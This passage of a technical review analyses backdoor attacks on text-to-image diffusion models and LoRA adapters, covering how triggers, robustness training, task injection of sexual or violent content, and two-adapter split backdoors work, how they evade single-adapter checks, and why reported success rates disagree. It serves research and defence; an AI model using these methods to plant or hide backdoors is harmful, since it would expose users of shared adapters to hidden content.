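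None of these tests separates the effect of the pull towards the target from that of the push away from the benign concept. A version with only the pull would resemble the method of Struppek and colleagues, applied to a LoRA. It might work nearly as well, and then the overshoot in the worked example would be an unnecessary side effect. If it failed, that would be good evidence that distance from the old meaning resolves the conflict.

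### Stacking several backdoored adapters

Because users often combine LoRAs, Lyu and colleagues tested stacks of up to four MasqLoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Adapters loaded | Object attack success | Object CLIP score | Style attack success | Style CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
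| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

Object backdoors lost 8.2 percentage points and style backdoors lost 15.9. Lyu and colleagues suggest that style adapters conflict with one another more than object adapters do. This is plausible, since styles all change the same brushwork and colours, while adapters for a car and a teapot mostly affect different parts of the picture or different prompts.

The CLIP scores for ordinary prompts fell too. Three object adapters had little effect, but adding a fourth lowered the score from 30.8 to 27.3. With styles, adding a second adapter was enough to lower the score by 3.3 points. A user who stacked four style adapters would see the pictures get worse and might remove some of the adapters without suspecting a backdoor.

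Every adapter in these stacks was backdoored, so the test does not cover the more likely situation of one backdoored LoRA among several clean ones. Clean adapters might interfere less because they contain no competing backdoors, or more because nobody designed them to avoid affecting the trigger.

### How precise the trigger is

Lyu and colleagues do not report a false activation rate for MasqLoRA. They generated 15,000 images from the plain car prompt to measure quality, but did not count unwanted cats, dogs and planes among them. They also did not test prompts that used the adjective with other nouns.

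The design of the loss gives some reason to expect the backdoor to affect prompts that use the trigger word with a different noun. The loss moves the encoding at a single trigger token, and the paper's later analysis of the adapter identifies "cool" as the word that changed. CLIP's text encoder encodes each token without using later words, so the encoding at "cool" is the same in "a cool car" and "a cool breeze". If training shifts that encoding towards "cat", it shifts in both prompts, and only the later positions or the denoiser can limit the cat to prompts about cars. They may well do so, but without a test on other nouns, it is unclear how reliably.

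Liu and Zhang provide evidence that the trigger is imprecise. To study detection, they trained 240 MasqLoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, half with object backdoors and half with style backdoors. They used 30 benign concepts, six triggers and six targets for each kind, and confirmed that the adapters worked well on clean and triggered prompts. The attack therefore does not depend on one particular combination of words, although they give no success rates.

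Liu and Zhang examined several kinds of LoRA backdoor and found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words with similar encodings, could also activate the backdoor. A backdoor tied to "fashion", for example, may also strengthen the adapter's response to "fashionable". Training seems to affect a small region around the trigger, as the low-pass comparison would predict. Users may therefore activate the backdoor more often than its maker intended, which increases its reach but also the chance that someone notices.

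A backdoor may also affect untriggered prompts that are related to its target. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied earlier attacks on text encoders, including the one by Struppek and colleagues. After an attack whose target was black-and-white photography, the untriggered prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" gave a colour picture. Among untriggered prompts, that attack moved the encodings of those related to the target 9.4 times as far as the encodings of unrelated ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was blur and 1.5 when it was a dog.

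Such local damage barely affects average quality scores, and Lyu and colleagues' object tests are even less likely to reveal it, because their only plain prompt was "a photo of a car". If a MasqLoRA adapter with a cat as its target had damaged the results of ordinary prompts about cats, the scores on those tests would not have changed. The contrastive loss includes nothing to prevent this damage, since it takes the meaning of "cat" from the clean encoder but does not require the adapted encoder to preserve it. Chen and Zhu did not test MasqLoRA, though, and a low-rank change might do less harm than retraining the whole encoder.

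The same abrupt change around the trigger could also reveal the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues suggest auditing a LoRA by checking whether it separates phrases that the base model treats as similar.

### Dependence on a trainable text encoder

MasqLoRA can move the trigger's encoding only if the LoRA changes the text encoder, as many LoRAs do. SDXL has two text encoders, so Lyu and colleagues adapted both and averaged their cosine similarities in the loss.

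Both of their test models are fairly old and use a U-Net, the type of denoiser in the original Stable Diffusion. Newer generators such as FLUX.1 use a transformer, and people often train LoRAs for them differently. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* adapts only the transformer and freezes both text encoders, CLIP and T5. Soboleva and colleagues also froze the text encoders, for both SDXL and FLUX.1.

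With frozen encoders, the encoding of "cool car" stays close to that of "car", so the denoiser alone has to separate them. An attacker could also adapt the text encoders, but the resulting FLUX.1 LoRA would differ from those made with the standard recipe. Unlike CLIP, T5 was not trained to match text to images, so changing a word's encoding in T5 may affect the image less predictably. *LoRango* reports small reruns of MasqLoRA in which the attack mostly failed on FLUX.1 and on Stable Diffusion 3, another transformer model.

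## Merging, moving and combining backdoored adapters

People who download a LoRA usually change its strength, load it on a different base model or combine it with other adapters. *SwiftDiffusion* (2024), a study of request logs from two image-generation services, reports that over 90% of requests to one service used two LoRAs, while nearly 74% of requests to the other used one. Each change alters the weights that a backdoor depends on, so an attacker who tests only one set-up may publish a backdoor that fails for many users.

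### Why reuse should weaken a backdoor

When a user loads two LoRAs, each adapted weight matrix becomes

$$W=W_0+\alpha_1\Delta_1+\alpha_2\Delta_2.$$

Here $W_0$ is the base model's matrix, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes stored in the two adapters, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their strengths. Users can also merge the adapters and publish the result as one file. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* guide describes several ways to do this. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, one method produces an adapter that gives the same output as the two originals used together at their chosen strengths.

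Suppose $\Delta_1$ contains a backdoor. Lowering $\alpha_1$ shrinks the backdoor along with the advertised style. Switching base models replaces $W_0$, which the attacker relied on during training. A second adapter adds $\Delta_2$, which the attacker has never seen. Merging by averaging halves the backdoor's weights each time, so five merges in a row leave 1/32 of the original change, or about 3%.

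Merging can damage clean adapters too. *LoRACLR* (Simsar et al., 2025) describes adding LoRAs by weighted sum as simple but prone to interference between their features. In an example from *LILAC* (2026), adapters for three particular subjects were merged. Concept fidelity stayed high, at 0.81, but similarity to the subjects' identities averaged 0.29, just below the 0.32 cut-off for a match. Changing the merge strength did not help. Merging would probably do similar damage to a backdoor that has to produce one recognisable face, while a backdoor that produces a simple logo or a broad category should survive more easily.

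Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, tested how well backdoors survive averaging. They used complete checkpoints of small generators that take no text prompt, so their results apply only loosely to LoRAs. They merged 14 pairs of checkpoints in equal proportions, each pair with a backdoor in one or both checkpoints. After merging, the backdoor never worked in ten cases, worked 0.2% of the time in one, and worked 48% to 100% of the time in the other three. Those three all used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging.

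When the backdoor survived in these tests, the merged model's ordinary pictures were poor. In two of the three cases, they had an FID of about 430, compared with 46 to 50 for the other attacks on the same image collection. Few people would keep or share a model that bad. In the third case, the FID was 140.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence for people who merge checkpoints. It looks for parts of each checkpoint that react unusually to artificial noise patterns and shrinks those parts' changes from a trusted original. After this treatment, no backdoor worked in any of the 14 merges. In one case examined more closely, shrinking all the changes also removed the backdoor, with a slightly better FID (51.7 against 57.1).

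### Training for the worst nearby change

Chen and colleagues designed an attack on LoRAs, called PoisonLoRA, to survive this kind of reuse. Ordinary training looks for weights that work well exactly as they are. PoisonLoRA looks for weights that still work after the most damaging small change:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L\big(\theta_b+\alpha(\Delta+\delta)\big),\qquad L=L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

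The base model's weights are $\theta_b$, the adapter's change is $\Delta$, and its strength is $\alpha$. The loss $L$ combines the backdoor's error with the error on ordinary prompts, balanced by $\lambda$. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any disturbance $\delta$ no larger than $\rho$ can cause, and the outer minimum gives the adapter for which that loss is lowest.

This training favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. For example, two solutions with a single weight each might have losses of $50x^2$ and $0.5x^2$ at a distance $x$ from the best value. Both losses are zero at the best value, but shifting the weight by 0.2 raises the first to 2 and the second to only 0.02. Training against the worst shift therefore picks the second solution, whereas ordinary training could settle on either.

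Chen and colleagues only disturb the adapter during training, although users will change the base model and the strength. Their justification is that both kinds of change have the same effect as some disturbance of the adapter. If the base model shifts by $\delta_b$ and the strength by $\delta_\alpha$, then

$$\theta_b+\delta_b+(\alpha+\delta_\alpha)\Delta=\theta_b+\alpha(\Delta+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\delta_b+\delta_\alpha\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

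Training that covers every disturbance up to size $\varepsilon$ therefore also covers the user's change. One weak point in this argument is that finding the disturbance that raises the loss most would take too long to do at every training step, so the attack approximates it with a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

Realistic changes to an adapter can also be large. Turning it down from full strength to half gives $\varepsilon=-\Delta/2$, a disturbance half as large as the adapter itself. Merging in another adapter of the same size at full strength gives a disturbance as large as the original adapter, but in a different direction. Reducing the strength directly shrinks the weights that hold the backdoor, whereas the other adapter's weights are mostly unrelated to it. A merge at full strength would therefore probably weaken the backdoor less than a large cut in strength.

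Chen and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to this worst-case training, but they did not test an otherwise identical attack without it. They compared their attack with ordinary poisoning, which almost never produced a working backdoor even before reuse, so they could not measure whether one would survive. Their results show that the method as a whole works, but not how much the flat region contributes.

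### Concept hijacking and task injection

PoisonLoRA comes in two forms, which share this principle but change the weights differently. Concept hijacking attaches a brand's logo or a phishing link to an ordinary word in users' prompts. The attacker trains a new adapter to imitate a popular one, a process called distillation. The attacker generates a small set of clean pictures with the popular adapter, then copies each one, adding the logo or link to the picture and the trigger word to its caption. One part of the loss trains the new adapter to predict the same noise as the popular one on clean pictures, another trains it to reproduce the altered pictures when the trigger is present, and a third preserves ordinary denoising. The result should look like a free copy of an adapter that people already want.

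Task injection hides the ability to make sexual or violent images behind a secret key. It edits the cross-attention layers without using any images, so that the key acts like a description of the prohibited content. The method is similar to EvilEdit's but stores the change in an adapter. A second condition keeps the results for ordinary prompts close to the original adapter's. The base model and adapter must already be able to generate the prohibited content, because the edit only redirects the key to something the model represents.

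Both the edit and the hijacking are feasible on a home computer. The edit took about 17 seconds and 0.23 gigabytes of memory. Hijacking took about 17 minutes for the link and 25 minutes for the logo, compared with 5 minutes for training a benign LoRA.

Chen and colleagues tested each of the four targets on five popular style adapters, generating 500 images per setting. Hijacking succeeded in 86% to 98% of images when the prompt contained the trigger and the activation word, and task injection succeeded in 85% to 100% with the secret key alone. The false activation rate on plain prompts was at most 4%.

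The activation word made the backdoor more effective in one form and less effective in the other. One link adapter produced its target in 97.8% of images with the activation word but in only 10.8% without it, because training had always presented the trigger in the adapter's own style. A victim of hijacking is therefore most exposed when using the adapter as intended. One adapter for line drawings produced violent images 98.0% of the time with the key alone but only 28.4% of the time when the prompt also called up the line-drawing style, so a buyer of the key would do better to leave that style out.

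Hijacking also needs an adapter with a high enough rank. The success rate for the link rose from near zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32. The rate for the logo rose over the same range, and both then levelled off. Image quality hardly changed with rank, so a moderately sized file is enough. The link appeared in under 30% of images with 5 training samples and in nearly all with 15.

### Turning the strength down

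Each style adapter's download page lists a recommended strength, but users often adjust it. The table below gives Chen and colleagues' success rates for each target, averaged over the five adapters they tested.

| Adapter strength | Phishing link | Brand logo | Sexual content | Violent content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 64% | 53% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 77% | 71% | 82% |
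| 0.9 | 84% | 88% | 80% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 93% | 89% | 98% |
| 1.4 | 90% | 98% | 98% | 75% |

Chen and colleagues' claim that the attack is robust across typical strengths is fair between about 0.9 and 1.2, but at half strength the link never appeared with any of the five adapters. Someone who finds a style too strong and turns it down to 0.7 would remove most of the link's effect without knowing the link was there.

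The logo fades more slowly, perhaps because the clean base model, without any LoRA, already drew it in 13.8% of images when the prompt contained the trigger. Clean adapters never produced the link, so a backdoored adapter has to create that association, whereas for the logo it only has to strengthen an existing one.

An attacker could publish an adapter with larger weights so that its backdoor still works after users turn the adapter down. This would make the backdoor easier to notice when the target is the link. On prompts that contained the activation word but not the trigger, the link's average false activation rate rose from 2% at strength 1.0 to 29% at strength 1.4. The rates for the other targets stayed at or below 10%.

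### Moving to another base model

Chen and colleagues trained all of their adapters on DreamShaper, a popular community model. They used Civitai's online generator to test one logo adapter and one link adapter on DreamShaper and three other base models, with 100 images per setting. Both adapters had success rates of 94% to 100% on all four models. On Liblib, a Chinese sharing site, success rates across five base models were 83% to 100% for the logo and 87% to 93% for the link. The link's success rate on DreamShaper there was 88%, no better than on most of the other models.

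These tests are good evidence that the backdoor can move between closely related base models. The models are all compatible with adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they share its architecture and much of what it learned. The adapters would not fit SDXL, whose layers have different sizes, so an attacker would have to train new ones.

The sampler, the rule the program uses to remove noise at each step, also had little effect on success. On Civitai, both targets appeared in every triggered image with all five samplers tested. False activation varied more. The link never activated falsely, but the logo appeared without its trigger in 8% to 10% of images with three samplers and in 23% and 24% with the other two. On Liblib the range was 12% to 27%.

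In the local tests, the same logo adapter had a false activation rate of 2%. Chen and colleagues describe accidental activation as near zero, which is therefore true of the link but not of the logo on the sites where people would use it. With some samplers, about one in four untriggered pictures contained the logo. At that rate, the adapter acts more like a general bias towards one brand than a backdoor that stays off until someone types the trigger. Users might still not notice, since a logo on a shirt is easy to overlook.

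### Merging with benign adapters

In their main merging test, Chen and colleagues combined a backdoored oil-painting adapter with a benign adapter for anime characters. They kept the backdoored adapter's weight at 1 and varied the benign adapter's weight.

| Weight of the benign adapter | Link, trigger only | Link, with the oil-painting activation word | Sexual content, key only | Sexual content, with the oil-painting activation word |
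|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| 1.00 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| 1.50 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 46.4% | 48.4% |

Merging the adapters at equal weights barely reduced the attack's success, but success dropped sharply once the benign adapter outweighed the backdoored one. For the link, adding the oil-painting activation word to the prompt recovered much of the loss, raising success from 29.4% to 75.2%. Success was 72.8% with both adapters' activation words, which someone who wanted to blend the two styles would include, and 21.8% with only the anime word. Neither word noticeably raised success for the sexual content, which is consistent with task injection, since its key does not depend on the adapter's style.

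Chen and colleagues then merged a backdoored adapter with a benign one and repeatedly merged the result with another, up to five times, using a merge ratio they describe as equal throughout. The logo and the link both appeared in 100% of triggered images at every stage they report. The link never appeared without its trigger, while the logo's false activation rate was 7% and 14% in the earlier merges and zero in the last two.

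Merging adapters with "equal" weights can mean averaging them or adding each at full strength. In MindSpore Lab's *Merge LoRAs*, a version of Hugging Face's guide for another software framework, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the average of two adapters. Five such averages in a row would leave about 3% of the backdoored weights. The link appeared every time in the chain, but it had failed completely at half strength in the earlier test, so the chain almost certainly added each adapter at or near full strength. In that case, the backdoored weights never shrink, and the test measures only how much the other adapters interfere.

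That is a realistic way to combine adapters, but not the only one. The same guide's example loads two LoRAs at strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, and at 0.7 the link worked only 14% of the time even without a second adapter. The result shows that a backdoor can survive being combined with many other adapters, but not how often it would survive at the weights people actually choose.

The number of merges is also slightly uncertain. The reported results start at a count of two, and the list of adapters in the chain has five names, including the two styles that carried the logo and the link in the other online tests. If the count includes the backdoored adapter itself, the longest chain had four merges. The paper's abstract mentions more than five merges, but its results do not cover that many.

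When Lyu and colleagues loaded four MasqLoRA adapters together, the adapters lost between 8 and 16 percentage points, which also suggests that interference alone seldom removes a backdoor.

### How far the "virus-like" claim holds

Chen and colleagues describe their backdoor as spreading like a virus, as people download a backdoored adapter, merge it with others and publish the result, which other people download and merge again. Each step is plausible. They cite a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results. Liu, Zhong and colleagues argue in *LoRATK*, a study of language models, that people are more willing to try a stranger's LoRA than a complete model without a track record.

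There is much less evidence that backdoored adapters actually spread. Chen and colleagues made all of the merges themselves. They kept their backdoored adapters private when they uploaded them to Civitai and Liblib, and deleted them after the tests. This was responsible, but it means that no one else downloaded, merged or republished them.

In their pilot, strangers downloaded LoRAs that the researchers had uploaded. The main text reports that these "benign-looking variants" of popular LoRAs gained over 100 downloads within 24 hours, and offers this as support for the idea that an attacker could get a first group of victims. The caption of the figure documenting the downloads says that the uploaded LoRA was benign, although the main text's wording could easily suggest a disguised backdoored adapter. The caption also says that the researchers deleted such uploads immediately afterwards to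 avoid affecting the originals' popularity.

The pilot therefore shows that a newcomer's version of a well-known adapter can find users quickly. It does not show whether a backdoored version would too, but people's image preferences give some reason to expect that it would. People who compared pairs of images from the original and backdoored adapters preferred the backdoored version in 40% to 60% of cases, depending on the adapter, which suggests that early users would have little reason to complain about quality.

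A backdoored adapter can be downloaded many times without spreading through merges. Suppose that every copy and every later merge is downloaded 100 times. The number of backdoored adapters then grows from one generation to the next only if, on average, more than one of those 100 people publishes a merge in which the backdoor still works. If one in a thousand does, each adapter leads to an average of 0.1 new ones, and the chain soon dies out. Nobody has measured this share, and it probably varies greatly between popular and obscure styles. Merging at low strengths would reduce it further.

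If such a backdoor spread, it would be difficult to trace. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that 86 of 155 patterns of reuse among language models were missing entirely from the models' declared metadata. Shared models rarely come with a machine-readable history of merges. The study does not cover image adapters, but if their makers keep equally poor records, a site that removed one backdoored LoRA would have trouble finding the adapters derived from it.

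### A backdoor split across two adapters

In PoisonLoRA, the backdoor has to keep working despite the presence of other adapters. *LoRango* presents a two-part attack in which another adapter is the trigger, so the hidden behaviour appears only when a user loads both LoRAs together.

Two adapters can together change an output that neither changes alone, even though loading both only adds their weight changes, because some of the network's layers multiply two internal signals. Suppose that a layer outputs $a\times b$, both signals start at zero, one adapter raises $a$ to 1 and the other raises $b$ to 1. With only one adapter loaded, the output stays at zero ($1\times0$ or $0\times1$), but with both it becomes $1\times1=1$.

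In the attack, one adapter adds a faint code to the model's internal signals. The other contains two opposing effects that almost cancel each other. The matching code upsets this balance, and the hidden effect appears. A different adapter lacks the right code, so the effects continue to cancel.

The part of a result that comes only from the combination is

$$I=y_{12}-y_1-y_2+y_0.$$

Here $y_{12}$ is some measurement of the output with both adapters, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same measurement with each adapter alone, and $y_0$ is the measurement with neither. If the adapters' effects add up, $I$ is zero. In the multiplication example it is $1-0-0+0=1$. Testing each adapter alone cannot reveal this term because $y_{12}$ can only be measured with both.

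On SDXL, the matched pair produced the target in 98.7% of 3,000 images, compared with 2.8% and 3.4% for the two altered adapters loaded separately. Attacks that changed the object, the style, the material or the structure of the scene succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, with 100 images tested for each type of change. In a separate test with six categories of prohibited content, 17 of the 24 combinations had a success rate of at least 80%.

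Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified which images were successes, and its labels did not always agree with a CLIP-based measure of how far the images had moved towards the target. In a weakened version of the attack, Gemini labelled 46% of images as successes although the average movement was close to zero. In the full attack both measures showed a clear effect, so the main result does not depend on Gemini's labels alone.

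The attack rarely works unless the two adapters are a matching pair. With four pairs, mismatched adapters produced a target in 0.5% of 1,200 images, and with eight pairs, they produced none in 5,600. *LoRango* also added four unrelated adapters, and the attack still succeeded 95% to 99% of the time for three of the targets and 87% for the change of style. On RealVisXL, a fine-tuned relative of SDXL, the same files worked in 95% to 100% of images without further training. Versions made for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 succeeded in 95% and 80% of images, but each was tested on only 20 images.

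The attack depends on the cancellation to work reliably and stay hidden. In one test, the complete pair succeeded in 99% of images. Removing the stage that cancels unmatched signals inside the network cut success to 66%, although each altered adapter alone stayed as close to its clean version as before. Removing only the stage that suppresses leftover effects on the finished picture left success at 97%, but pictures made with an altered adapter alone then differed about 14 times as much from those made with its clean version. Removing both stages cut success to 51%. A cruder attack of this type might therefore fail often or be detected by an ordinary check of single adapters, while the complete version would probably avoid both problems.

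A site that generates test images with each new LoRA separately would therefore find both adapters normal. Testing every combination is hardly practical. One of the services in the *SwiftDiffusion* study had 6,908 different LoRAs in its logs, which can form $6{,}908\times6{,}907/2$, or about 23.9 million, pairs. Ten test images per pair would mean 239 million images, and every new upload would add thousands more pairs.

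The same numbers also make the attack harder, because two adapters chosen at random from such a collection would almost never be the matching pair. The attacker therefore has to persuade people to use both, for example by presenting them as a subject and a style that go well together. The operator of an online generator could concentrate on the pairs that users request, since it knows which adapters each request loads. A user with a local copy can compare the four outputs in the formula above, using the same prompt and starting noise each time.

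Merging can even expose this backdoor. If someone merges the matching pair at full strength into one file, that file always contains both halves, so the target should appear in ordinary test images made with that adapter alone.

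## Why reported success rates disagree

Huang and colleagues report 99.3% success for their new-token attack. Researchers who reran the group's personalisation attacks got success rates from 0% to 89.6%. MasqLoRA, the LoRA attack by Lyu and colleagues, also succeeded less often when others ran it.

| Attack | Its own paper | Rerun by Lyu and colleagues, SD 1.5 | Rerun in *LoRango*, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
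| Personalisation | 99.3% (new token), 44% to 100% (existing tokens) | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| BadT2I, object version | 65.8% and 73% | 75.2% | 54.1% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 98.3% | 73.2% |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% on SD 1.5, 99.6% on SDXL | own attack | 90.3% |

All of these reruns come from papers that introduce a competing attack. Researchers know their own method best and have an incentive to tune it, so they may tune rival methods less carefully. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because BadT2I did slightly better in Lyu and colleagues' rerun than in its own paper.

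### Different attacks under one name

Some of the disagreement disappears when the two personalisation attacks are considered separately. Lyu and colleagues don't say which one they reran, but they list 860 million altered parameters, the size of the whole denoiser. That suggests they reran the existing-token attack, which uses DreamBooth. Their 82.5% success rate falls within the range that Huang and colleagues report for that attack, so the two papers may not disagree.

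The rerun in *LoRango* is harder to identify because its table lists 768 million parameters, while SDXL's denoiser has 2.57 billion and a new token embedding has at most a few thousand.

Chen and colleagues got success rates of 0% to 3.2% when they adapted the attack to LoRA. They call it "LegacyBA", so they too probably used the existing-token version. They describe the attack as designed for LoRA, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on textual inversion and DreamBooth. Chen and colleagues also used different training data, giving each baseline 50 samples, 10 of them poisoned, whereas Huang and colleagues normally trained on target pictures alone. When Huang and colleagues included only one or two target pictures in a set of six, the existing-token attack almost never worked either. These results are only loosely comparable, because Huang and colleagues' clean pictures carried the trigger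 caption and Chen and colleagues' probably did not.

The adapted attack produced a brand logo in 3.2% of images. Clean adapters produced it in 4.4% to 11.0% of images when the prompt contained the trigger, so the 3.2% is no evidence that the attack worked. Success rates for attacks that did work also need to be corrected for the clean adapter's rate. One PoisonLoRA adapter produced the logo in 92% of images, but its clean original did so in 11%.

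The drop in MasqLoRA's success rate from 99.6% to 90.3% is harder to explain, since both tests used SDXL and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the images. The prompts, targets or training may have differed. The table in *LoRango* gives 3,000 images per success rate but not how many prompts produced them. It also lists a CLIP score of 32.01 for MasqLoRA, the same as in Lyu and colleagues' paper. Independent measurements rarely agree that closely, so at least this figure may have come from that paper.

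### One benchmark for the older attacks

*BackdoorDM* offers a more independent comparison. It reran five object-replacement attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each meant to turn a dog into a cat. The test prompts were human-written captions of everyday photographs from MS-COCO, so the trigger had to work inside descriptions of whole scenes. *BackdoorDM* evaluated the generated images with a vision transformer (ViT), which assigns each image one label from a fixed list, and with GPT-4o, which answered questions about each image and checked how many of the prompt's other details survived.

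| Attack | Success, ViT | Success, GPT-4o | Other details kept | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 |
| Personalisation, new token | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.44 |
| Personalisation, existing tokens | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.25 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.67 |
| BadT2I, object version | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 17.95 |

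The benchmark supports Huang and colleagues' preference for the new-token attack, but not their near-perfect success rate. In longer prompts, the new token usually produced a cat but lost most of the rest of the scene, a weakness that their one-line prompts could not reveal. A user who asked for a dog on a crowded beach and got only a cat would notice the missing beach as well as the wrong animal.

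EvilEdit's success rate fell from 100% in its own paper to 61.1% or 37.1% here, but it kept more of the scene than any other attack. Which attack is best depends on whether the attacker only needs the target to appear or also needs the picture to be believable.

Training time is another likely source of disagreement. The DreamBooth-type attack took 144 seconds to plant in the EvilEdit paper and 2,663 seconds in *BackdoorDM*. Slower hardware is unlikely to explain the difference, because BadT2I ran about three times faster in *BackdoorDM* than in the EvilEdit paper. The longer DreamBooth run also did more damage, with an FID about 20 points worse than that of the new-token model, which is effectively a clean model on ordinary prompts. In the EvilEdit paper, the attack's FID was only about 5 points worse than the clean model's.

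The choice of target matters at least as much. BadT2I's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 40.3% for replacing a dog with a cat, 91.3% for turning the picture black and white and 99.6% for adding a patch in the corner. Only the replacement has to remove the dog. Even among replacements, the success rate of Huang and colleagues' existing-token attack ranged from 44% to 99% with the same phrase and five different objects. None of these papers systematically varies the distance between the benign concept and the target, so a result for "car" and "cat" does not reliably predict the result for "dog" and "cat".

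The base model's effect is less predictable. In *BackdoorDM*, most attacks did worse on Stable Diffusion 2 than on version 1.5, perhaps because the newer model is more robust. But the SilentBadDiffusion poisoning attack mostly did better on later versions, so no single correction for the base model would suit every attack.

*BackdoorDM* predates MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA and includes neither. Liu and Zhang's detection study used MasqLoRA adapters but gave no success rates for them, so the LoRA attacks still lack a comparable independent test.

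### What the judge counts

*BackdoorDM* scored the same kinds of images with two judges, a ViT and GPT-4o, and their results differed by up to 24 points. The ViT gives each picture a single label, so it may label a cat on a sofa as "sofa". When prompts asked for a dog without the trigger, it recognised a dog in only 51.7% of the new-token model's images, although that model draws ordinary prompts just as a clean one does. Single-label judging gives higher scores to attacks that fill the frame with the target. The ViT's scores were close to GPT-4o's for Rickrolling the Artist, which discards almost everything else in the prompt, and differed most for EvilEdit, which keeps the scene.

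The two-class CLIP test that Huang and colleagues used can also count a spoiled picture that shows neither class as a success, because it assigns every picture to one of the two.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the images first, then had people carefully relabel the ones it rejected and only skim the rest. This procedure is better at catching missed targets than false alarms, so it is more likely to raise a success rate than to lower it. For sexual and violent content, the researchers used other recognition programs.

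They also checked their automatic judges against 500 human-labelled images for each target. For sexual content, the automatic judge found the target in 84.4% of images and people found it in 98.4%, so the choice of judge alone changed the result by 14 points. The check is much less informative about false alarms, because nearly every image contained the target. Their percentages imply that only 18 of the 500 logo images had no logo, and that the judge wrongly accepted 10 of those. They were probably near misses, such as distorted logos, but 18 images are too few to tell. Tests of false activation consist mostly of images without the target, the kind on which this judge has been checked least.

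Lyu and colleagues and *LoRango* both use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and report no comparison with human labels. Sharing a judge makes their numbers easier to compare, but any error it makes would affect both.

### Twenty images, or thousands from one prompt

The lowest scores for MasqLoRA come from very small samples. In *LoRango*, it succeeded in 20% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX.1, with 20 images for each model, or 4 and 5 successes. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible underlying rates:

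$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 5 successes in 20, the formula gives 0.290 ± 0.178, or about 11% to 47%. For 4 successes in 20, it gives 8% to 42%, so the test cannot show which of the two models is harder to attack.

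LoRango's own attack succeeded in 16 of 20 images on FLUX.1, giving a confidence interval of 58% to 92%. This does not overlap with MasqLoRA's interval, so the difference in success rates is probably real for the adapters tested. But Lyu and colleagues designed MasqLoRA for older models, and a version better adapted to the newer ones might succeed much more often.

More images make the interval narrower, but only for the prompts that produced them. Lyu and colleagues made 5,000 triggered images for each target, all from one prompt. If success varies between prompts, the variance of the measured average is

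$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{mk},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts, $k$ is the number of images per prompt, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rate between prompts, and the bar means an average over prompts. Raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. With a single prompt, the first term stays at its full size however many images the researchers generate.

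Suppose a backdoor works 95% of the time on 70% of prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average success rate of 69.5%. A test of 5,000 images from one prompt would give a rate near 95% or near 10%, with a margin of error below one percentage point, but either result would be a very poor estimate of the average. These numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic. The success rate of one of Chen and colleagues' adapters fell from 97.8% to 10.8% when the activation word was missing.

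Chen and colleagues used 50 captions with ten images each, for a total of 500 images. In the invented example, that design would have a margin of about 11 points. Using 500 different captions with one image each would cut the margin to about 4 points.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would name the exact version of each attack and run all of them on the same base models, with similar effort spent on tuning. It would include several targets, both close to the benign concept and far from it, and would train each backdoor more than once, since a single adapter may be unusually good or bad. Several hundred varied prompts would be more useful than thousands of images from one prompt. The clean model should get the same triggered prompts, so that readers can subtract how often it produces the target anyway. Researchers should also test the judge on images with and without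 the target.

The comparison would also have to count false activations, which many papers leave out and even *BackdoorDM* does not measure. Its tests on ordinary prompts check whether the requested content appears, but not whether the backdoor's target does. Suppose users type a trigger in 0.5% of prompts, and the backdoor activates for 99% of those prompts and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 images, about 249 would show the target, and 199 of those, or about four-fifths, would be false activations.

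Plain prompts such as "a photo of a car" are too easy a test of whether a backdoor fires when it shouldn't. The prompts should also include parts of the trigger, the trigger word beside other nouns, and innocent requests for things related to the target. For an adapter, they should include its activation word, with the adapter set to the strengths people use.

Measuring false activation rates also takes large samples. Chen and colleagues' main results give rates of 0%, 2%, 4% or 6%. These are all multiples of 2%, which suggests they used 50 images per rate rather than the 500 they used for attack success. If none of 50 images shows a false activation, the true rate could still be up to 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 images with no false activations.

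## What model-sharing sites check and what has been found on them

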